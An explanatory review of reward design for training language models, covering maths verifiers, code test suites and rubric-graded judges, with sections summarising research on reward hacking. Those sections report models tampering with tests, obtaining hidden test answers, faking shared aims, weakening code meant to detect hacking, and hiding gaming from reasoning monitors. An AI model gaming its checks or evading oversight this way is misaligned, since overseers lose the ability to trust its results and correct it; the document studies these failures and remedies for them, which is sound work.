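Singh and colleagues' default verifier read the number in the box at the end of an answer, but if there was no box, it took the last number in the text as the answer. In some runs, the model gradually stopped boxing its answers, since the reward did not require it. In one study, 49 of 408 evaluations showed this drift, defined as accuracy more than 10 points higher under the default verifier than under one that accepted only boxed answers. The drift occurred both with and without the methods under test, so it could have biased a comparison in either direction.

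They then retrained the affected set-ups with the strict verifier as the reward. None of 2,196 evaluations showed the drift, and accuracy did not fall. Changing one rule was enough here because the desired behaviour was easy to state and a program could check it exactly.

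## Test suites as the reward for coding models

A verifier for mathematics compares the model's answer with the known one. Two correct programs can look different, so a verifier for code has to run the program. Suppose a language model must write a function that returns the largest number in a list. The verifier runs the function on lists such as [3, 1, 2] and [4, 9] and checks that it returns 3 and 9. Each input with its expected output is a *test*, and all the tests for one problem make up its *test suite*.

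### From a program to a reward

The usual reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, used it to train models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and also gave 0 to programs that ran for too long. With 64 parallel processes, checking 1,024 programs took 552 seconds on average, compared with 3.9 seconds for 1,024 mathematics answers, so they trained on mathematics and code in separate stages. On LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems, the smaller model's score rose from 37.6 to 44.4 percent after the mathematics stage, which did not involve running programs, and to 51.8 percent after the code stage.

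Partial credit makes the reward denser. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) rewards a program by the share of hidden tests it passes, and shows the model one failed public test before its next attempt. This reward can give a wrong program too much credit. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a function that always returns the first number passes every test in which the largest number comes first. If half the tests are like that, it earns half the reward without comparing any numbers.

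In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) kept partial credit small. A program earns 1.1 for passing all the tests, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise 0.1 times the fraction of tests it passes. A program that passes half the tests earns 0.05, and one that passes 39 of 40 earns just under 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues trained with GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group of eight answers. A program that fails some tests earns a tenth of the fraction it passes. If four programs pass half the tests and the other four pass three-quarters, their rewards of 0.05 and 0.075 become weights of −1 and +1. With an all-or-nothing reward, the model would learn nothing from this group. But if one program is correct and the other seven pass 39 of 40 tests, the weights are +2.65 and −0.38, the same as without partial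 credit. Partial credit therefore matters mainly when every attempt fails, which may be why results hardly changed when they varied the factor of a tenth between 0.05 and 0.20, but dropped clearly when they set it to zero.

### Other signals a designer can use

Tests are the most direct reward for code, but not every task has them. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and sorts the rewards into five kinds.

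| Signal | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Whether the program compiles and passes its tests | Sparse, and slow for large projects |
| Coverage | How much of a program the generated inputs reach | Measures exploration, not correctness |
| Similarity | Overlap with a reference solution | Similar text can behave differently |
| Retrieval | Whether the model ranks the relevant files or snippets highly | Covers only the search for code |
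| Preference | A learned judgement of qualities such as readability | Open to reward hacking, and can drift |

Masud and colleagues recommend using test execution as the main signal wherever tests are available and take little compute to run, with the other signals as supplements. They warn against combining signals in a weighted sum, although many of the projects they reviewed do this. Suppose a reward gives 0.4 for passing the tests and up to 0.6 for similarity to a reference solution. A correct program with an original approach and a similarity of 0.2 receives 0.52. A near-copy of the reference with one wrong comparison sign and a similarity of 0.95 fails the tests but receives 0.57. Posterior-GRPO, one of the reviewed systems, avoids this problem by scoring the quality of the model's reasoning only when the program passes its tests.

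### Wrong programs that pass

A test suite can pass a wrong program, an error researchers call a *false positive*. Suppose a function that should return the largest number in a list starts with 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. It works for every list that contains a positive number but fails for [−5, −2], where it returns 0. If no test uses a list of only negative numbers, the faulty function earns the full reward.

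Making the tests harder does not always help. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, DeepCoder's developers rewarded the coding model only for passing all of a problem's 15 most challenging tests, which they identified by input length. Yet Chen and colleagues found wrong programs that passed all the selected tests in DeepCoder's training data but failed the official ones. Even a list of a million positive numbers would not expose the faulty function above.

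When Chen and colleagues mixed problems with weak tests into their training data, the model's accuracy on separate problems dropped suddenly partway through training. They suspect the model had learned to ignore unusual inputs or to write simple programs that are too slow for large inputs.

Zhang and colleagues used faulty programs to find better tests. A language model wrote the programs for each problem, and the researchers kept those that passed some but not all of the existing tests. They then asked the model for new tests that the reference solution would pass and at least one faulty program would fail. Finally, they grouped the tests by which faulty programs they caught and picked some from each group, so that 40 tests did not all catch the same mistake.

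With an all-or-nothing reward, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 67.8 percent on LiveCodeBench after training on these tests, compared with 65.4 percent on the original ones. Adding partial credit raised the score to 68.4 percent, so better tests accounted for most of the improvement. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which built tests for 26,600 problems, also reports that better tests lead to better models. But when Zhang and colleagues reimplemented its method, the model trained on the resulting tests scored 65.3 percent, no better than with the original tests. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues limited every method to about 40 tests per problem, or because their reimplementation was not as good as the original.

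### Correct programs that fail

A test suite can also reject a correct program, which is a *false negative*. A test for the largest-number function might expect, for an empty list, a particular error message that the task never mentioned. Chen and colleagues added training problems whose tests they could not verify or whose official solutions failed. The model stopped improving at a lower level than without them, possibly because it learned to avoid correct methods that the faulty tests penalized.

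OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how often this happens even after expert review. SWE-bench is an evaluation set of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. The model has to fix each problem without seeing the tests, which come mostly from the project's own developers. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

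The 2026 audit examined the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one problem's tests covered three bugs that a developer had fixed at once, but the description mentioned only one.

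The 59.4 percent applies to problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely. The 82 faulty problems are about 16 percent of all 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 percent, and the best score at the time of the audit was 80.9 percent.

Some models solved problems with faulty tests by remembering details that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Rewarding models for passing such tests during training would favour those that had memorised a project's history over those that could fix its bugs.

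SWE-bench's tests also accept some wrong fixes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11 percent of the fixes that pass the tests are wrong, which raises reported scores by 6.4 percentage points on average. The estimate assumes that wrong fixes are spread evenly among the fixes that behaved differently from the developers' own.

In its audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Its later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass.

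### When the model games the tests

A model can also earn the reward without solving the problem, by interfering with the checking process or finding the expected answers. This is reward hacking, and unlike an ordinary false positive, it can work on every problem that the same program checks. In *Steering RL Training*, a model with 4 billion parameters trained on programming problems in an environment that let it tamper with the check. Without being told to, it learned to tamper within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run the researchers observed, and afterwards did so 79 percent of the time.

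In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers studied the consequences of reward hacking in the company's own training environments. They took a model trained to predict text and taught it about ways to game tests, either through specially written documents or in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be gamed. By the end of training, the model gamed the tests in nearly every attempt at these tasks.

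At about the same point in training, the model also became more likely to pretend to share its developers' aims and to cooperate with people who had harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code in 12 percent of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat-style requests made the model behave well in chats, but some of the bad behaviour remained in longer tasks with tools.

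The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and told the model about the loopholes, so the study does not measure how often ordinary training goes wrong this way. It does show that a faulty test suite can cause harm beyond the task it was meant to check.

Three remedies worked: preventing the gaming, making the safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions say that gaming the tests is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still gamed the tests, but its other bad behaviour fell by roughly three-quarters or more. This is probably because a model learns to break rules in general when it breaks them to earn reward, but not when it has permission to game the tests.

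### Eleven hours or more than 270

Gaming also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated in the same way. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids.

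| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure can understate what a model could have done honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

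The post does not say whether training on tests caused the cheating, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats. METR signed a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post, but says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Weighing the remedies

Stricter tests reduce false positives but can also reject correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports a problem for which new tests cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 20.28 to 3.00 percent, but also cut the share of correct programs that passed from 100 to 80.52 percent.

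Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model solves the problem. If it succeeds in 5 percent of attempts, only about 21 percent of the programs that earn the reward under the old tests are correct, because the model writes so many wrong programs that many pass. The new tests raise that share to about 59 percent. If the model succeeds half the time, the new tests raise the share from about 83 percent to 96 percent, while still rejecting a fifth of the correct programs. Strict tests are therefore most valuable early in training or on hard problems. On another problem in the same project, the new tests took so long to run that most correct programs failed.

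Zhang and colleagues checked their tests in several ways and still missed faults. A separate program rejected about 30 percent of the new tests as invalid, and when people inspected a sample of the rest, about 10 percent were still invalid. If each of a problem's 40 tests had an independent 10 percent chance of rejecting correct programs, only 1.5 percent of problems would have a sound suite. Training would hardly have worked with so few sound suites, so the faulty tests are probably concentrated in certain problems or often harmless. Partial credit helped more when the tests were worse, adding 0.6 points on LiveCodeBench with the checked tests and 1.2 points without the check. Zhang and colleagues also needed a correct solution to every problem, which most everyday programming tasks don't have.

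Hidden tests stop a model from writing a program that handles only the inputs it has seen, but they do not help if the model can access them. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to obtain information about the hidden tests in one task and source code that revealed the expected answer in another. The checking program, its files and the expected answers therefore have to be kept out of the model's reach, which is a matter of computer security rather than test quality.

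Penalising gamed answers requires a detector, which may be another model or a program that looks for signs of tampering. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly 5 percent of the time and can always pass by gaming the tests. If the detector catches 90 percent of gamed answers and the designer gives them 0, gaming earns an average of 0.1, twice as much as honest work. If caught answers earn −1 instead, gaming averages −0.8. But because training favours whatever the detector misses, the detector's catch rate may fall, and below 47.5 percent gaming earns more than honest work. *Steering RL Training* also tests screening, which removes flagged answers from the training data. Screening alone doesn't penalise gaming, and gamed answers that the detector misses still earn the full reward.

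Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a model for what it writes in its visible reasoning can hide gaming without ending it. METR lists OpenAI's decision not to train against this reasoning as a good safety practice, since it gives the model less reason to conceal what it is doing.

Changing the instructions takes little effort, and a second experiment supports part of Anthropic's result. *Countdown-Code* (2026) added a sentence hinting at a loophole to the instructions of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, during training. The models exploited the loophole in nearly 100 percent of training attempts, but almost never once the sentence was removed. Adding the sentence limits the damage but doesn't fix the reward. A model that games nearly every training task gets little practice at solving them, so the designer still has to close the loophole to get a better programmer.

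It is also hard to tell when a remedy has worked. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see, because this suggests OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

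## Rubric-graded rewards for medical and science answers

A program can check code by running it, but it cannot check most answers to medical questions. Suppose a parent asks at what age children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation that can happen when an adult pulls a small child by the hand. Two good answers may be worded very differently, so comparing them with a stored answer is unreliable. An answer also has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe, and it may meet some of these criteria but not others.

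A reward model trained on human comparisons can score medical and science answers, but it needs many comparisons and tends to favour superficial features such as length. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each question its own *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. A second language model, the *judge*, reads the question, the answer and the rubric, and the reward depends on which criteria the judge marks as met.

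### From criteria to a score

Desirable features have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. Suppose the rubric for the parent's question has three criteria:

- The answer states that the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 (weight 5).
- It explains why the injury becomes rare in older children (weight 3).
- It includes treatment advice that the parent did not ask for (weight −2).

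An answer gets points equal to the weight of each desirable criterion it meets and the size of each negative weight it avoids. Dividing by the sum of all the sizes, here 10, gives a score between 0 and 1. An answer that gives only the age range meets the first criterion and neither of the others, so it scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A blank answer scores 0.2, which does no harm because GRPO only compares answers to the same question. Adding both the explanation and the unwanted advice to the age range meets all three criteria and raises the score from 0.7 to 0.8.

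Gunjal and colleagues point out that checking a mathematics answer is a special case of rubric grading, with a single criterion. Rubrics can also help when the final answer is checkable. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a reward based only on the final answer would miss.

### Who writes the rubrics

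Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations, but few such rubric collections exist. Gunjal and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write rubrics for 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini write them for about 20,000 science questions. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria, based on a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model.

To compare sources of rubrics, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others:

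| What the judge received during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In every row, the judge gave one overall mark. With rubrics, this generally worked better than adding up fixed weights. The model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians', so most of the effort of specifying the reward moves to the reference answers. Of the 12 points gained, 7.8 came from showing the judge a reference answer and 4.2 from turning that answer into a rubric.

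In the main experiments, the best version achieved relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over a model trained on the judge's bare scores. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so a model that had learned to exploit that judge would also have done well on HealthBench. The GPQA gain is smaller but does not have this weakness.

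### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used different judges to supply the reward and to measure quality. Like Gunjal and colleagues, they worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. In each field, one run took its reward from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another from a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a reference panel, marking the same answers against the same rubrics, but their marks were not used in training.

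Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both fields. Designers use weak judges because they are cheap. The medical run needed about a million judgements (12,519 questions × 16 answers × 5 passes through the data). *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that are 20 to 25 times those for GPT-4o-mini. If each judgement took 3,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output, a million judgements would cost about $1,350 with GPT-4o-mini and $31,500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

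Mahmoud and colleagues measured hacking with an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge marked as met but had not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the newly credited criteria are worth 10 points and the panel unanimously rejects 4 points' worth, the rate is 40 percent.

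| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most newly credited criteria were ones the panel thought the answer did not meet. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise on the medical questions. These figures are conservative because the panel had to be unanimous.

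The HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern. The untrained model scored 0.214. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper gives 25 percent, but the scores in its table work out to 19.) With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The panel's members are also language models. On a separate set of answers, they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other. The weak judge's score for agreement with those experts was only 4 to 6 points below the strong judge's on a 100-point scale. A modest difference between judges on ordinary answers can therefore become a large one once a policy trains against the judge.

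The 53,447 wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. If a criterion requires the answer to say that the injury is less common after age 5 and very rare after 7, the judge may accept an answer that gives only one of the two ages, infer the claim from a remark that toddlers are most at risk, or accept any sentence about age and injury. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

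Running a frontier panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a warning signal that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the signal is the gap between the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judge's reward kept rising until near the end of training.

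In the same test, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 on the medical questions when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Training with the weak judge raised the score without the rubric to at most 0.38. The model could already write most of what the rubric required but had not learned to do so without seeing it.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed with a known bias. One judge scores the answer normally, and a second adds 0.5 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature. The features were particular words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a set format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bias on instruction-following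 tasks and on HealthBench, for eight runs in total.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. Hacking began after 68 steps for blessings on HealthBench, and after 460 and 478 steps for self-praise in the two settings. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each feature appeared in good answers before hacking began. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, so ordinary learning worked against it. Blessings on HealthBench were about equally common in both. The pattern held across the six runs, a small sample.

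The set format also spread slowly after the policy found it. When told to use it, the untrained model succeeded in 66 percent of attempts, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features.

Planted biases substantially hurt performance in some runs. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training raised its score to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

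Wang and colleagues then gave an AI agent the training logs, without the separate clean and biased scores, and asked it to find where hacking began. The best version's estimate was within 16 steps in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, where the set format had spread gradually. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The agent did better because it compared early and late answers. Hacking occurred in all six runs, so the comparison does not measure false alarms.

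### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A better judge does not help if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 questions. When the three frontier models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions. When they compared the answers without it, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. Without the rubric, they gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

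| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The strong judge still helped, since the medical model trained with the weak judge lost more than twice as much overall quality as the one trained with the strong judge. In science, the model trained with the strong judge came closest to the original, but graders without the rubric preferred it to the original on only 37.6 percent of questions.

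Mahmoud and colleagues trace the loss to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that require an answer to include something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

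For example, one rubric that Yang and colleagues print is for a real question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow. One sentence would answer the question, but the rubric has 16 criteria. They include having a section titled "Upper Age Limit", giving a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and using each of two medical names for the injury at least twice. Only two criteria are about being brief or staying on the subject.

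However, the graders without the rubric were not neutral about length, because they were instructed to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Longer answers contain more false claims partly because they contain more claims overall, and meeting more inclusion criteria was not associated with a higher proportion of false claims. The evidence linking the rubrics to the decline is also correlational and comes from one training run per configuration. On HealthBench questions, the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24, so the size of the loss depends on the questions.

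### Dropping criteria at random

If a rubric always rewards good organisation, a policy can learn to begin every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the question. Yang and colleagues tried to make such tricks less reliable with *rubric dropout*, which removes a random share of the criteria at each training step and calculates the reward from the rest. The program scores all 16 answers to a question on the same reduced rubric so that GRPO can compare them. The judge still marks every criterion in a single call, so dropout adds almost no computation.

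Suppose two answers each lead the others by 6 points, one through a single criterion worth 6 and the other through six criteria worth 1 each. If the program drops each criterion half the time, the first answer's lead is 6 in half of the steps and 0 in the other half. The second answer's lead also averages 3, but it is between 2 and 4 in 78 percent of steps. Broad improvements therefore get a steadier reward than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

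They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to questions from two other datasets, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table gives the average of these scores, in percent, over steps 400 to 600.

| Parameters | Field | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
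| 8 billion | Medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. On science questions, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar (67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with it), so dropout would help much less if a designer could stop training at the peak. The warning signal that Mahmoud and colleagues developed might show when to stop, but nobody has tested it together with dropout.

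The medical gains are uncertain because most settings had only one run. The largest gain was 3 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model, but when Yang and colleagues repeated that run, it scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. The science gains for the largest model, 6.4 and 7.0 points, are much larger than the difference between those two runs.

Removing 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, probably because the rest no longer covered everything that matters. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group, scored 27.0 on the medical questions, also below the 28.2 scored with no change. That method may have concentrated the reward on the criteria the policy was learning to game. Yang and colleagues used a simplified version of it, so the original might do better.

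Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria all ask for the age range and the program drops each with probability one half, it drops all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping criteria separately, though the two repeated runs differed by more than that.

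Dropout cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric. If no criterion mentions irrelevant detail, a padded answer loses no points, whichever criteria are selected. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults, rebalancing the weights, or updating rubrics during training, but they tested none of these.

### Using code for the criteria it can check

A program can check some rubric criteria without a judge's opinion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei, applies this idea to questions about images, such as charts and geometry diagrams. For each checkable criterion, a language model copies the relevant value out of the answer, and a program compares it with the correct value. A judge model marks the remaining criteria. The model that extracts the value never sees the correct value, because it might copy that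 instead. Neither model sees the image, because a model that did might work out the solution itself and credit an answer that never stated it.

They also changed the scoring so that an answer that fails any essential criterion gets a reward of 0. This prevents good marks on other criteria from making up for the failure, which can happen with the weighted sums that Masud and colleagues warn against.

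Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three collections of questions. The model averaged 73.5 percent on 15 tests before training. Final-answer rewards raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 percent, and rubric rewards raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 percent. The rubric rewards' advantage of 0.8 to 1.7 points combines the effects of using rubrics and of marking them more carefully. For both methods, the results come from the checkpoint that scored best on the same 15 tests, which probably inflates the scores.

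In a separate audit of the grading alone, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 deliberately bad answers and measured how often the system gave them undeserved credit. Without the program's checks, it gave undeserved credit to 15.1 percent of answers that never stated a conclusion and 21.2 percent of those designed to fool it. With the checks, the figures were 11.5 and 18.0 percent. Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95 percent either way, so a test on ordinary answers alone would not have revealed the difference.
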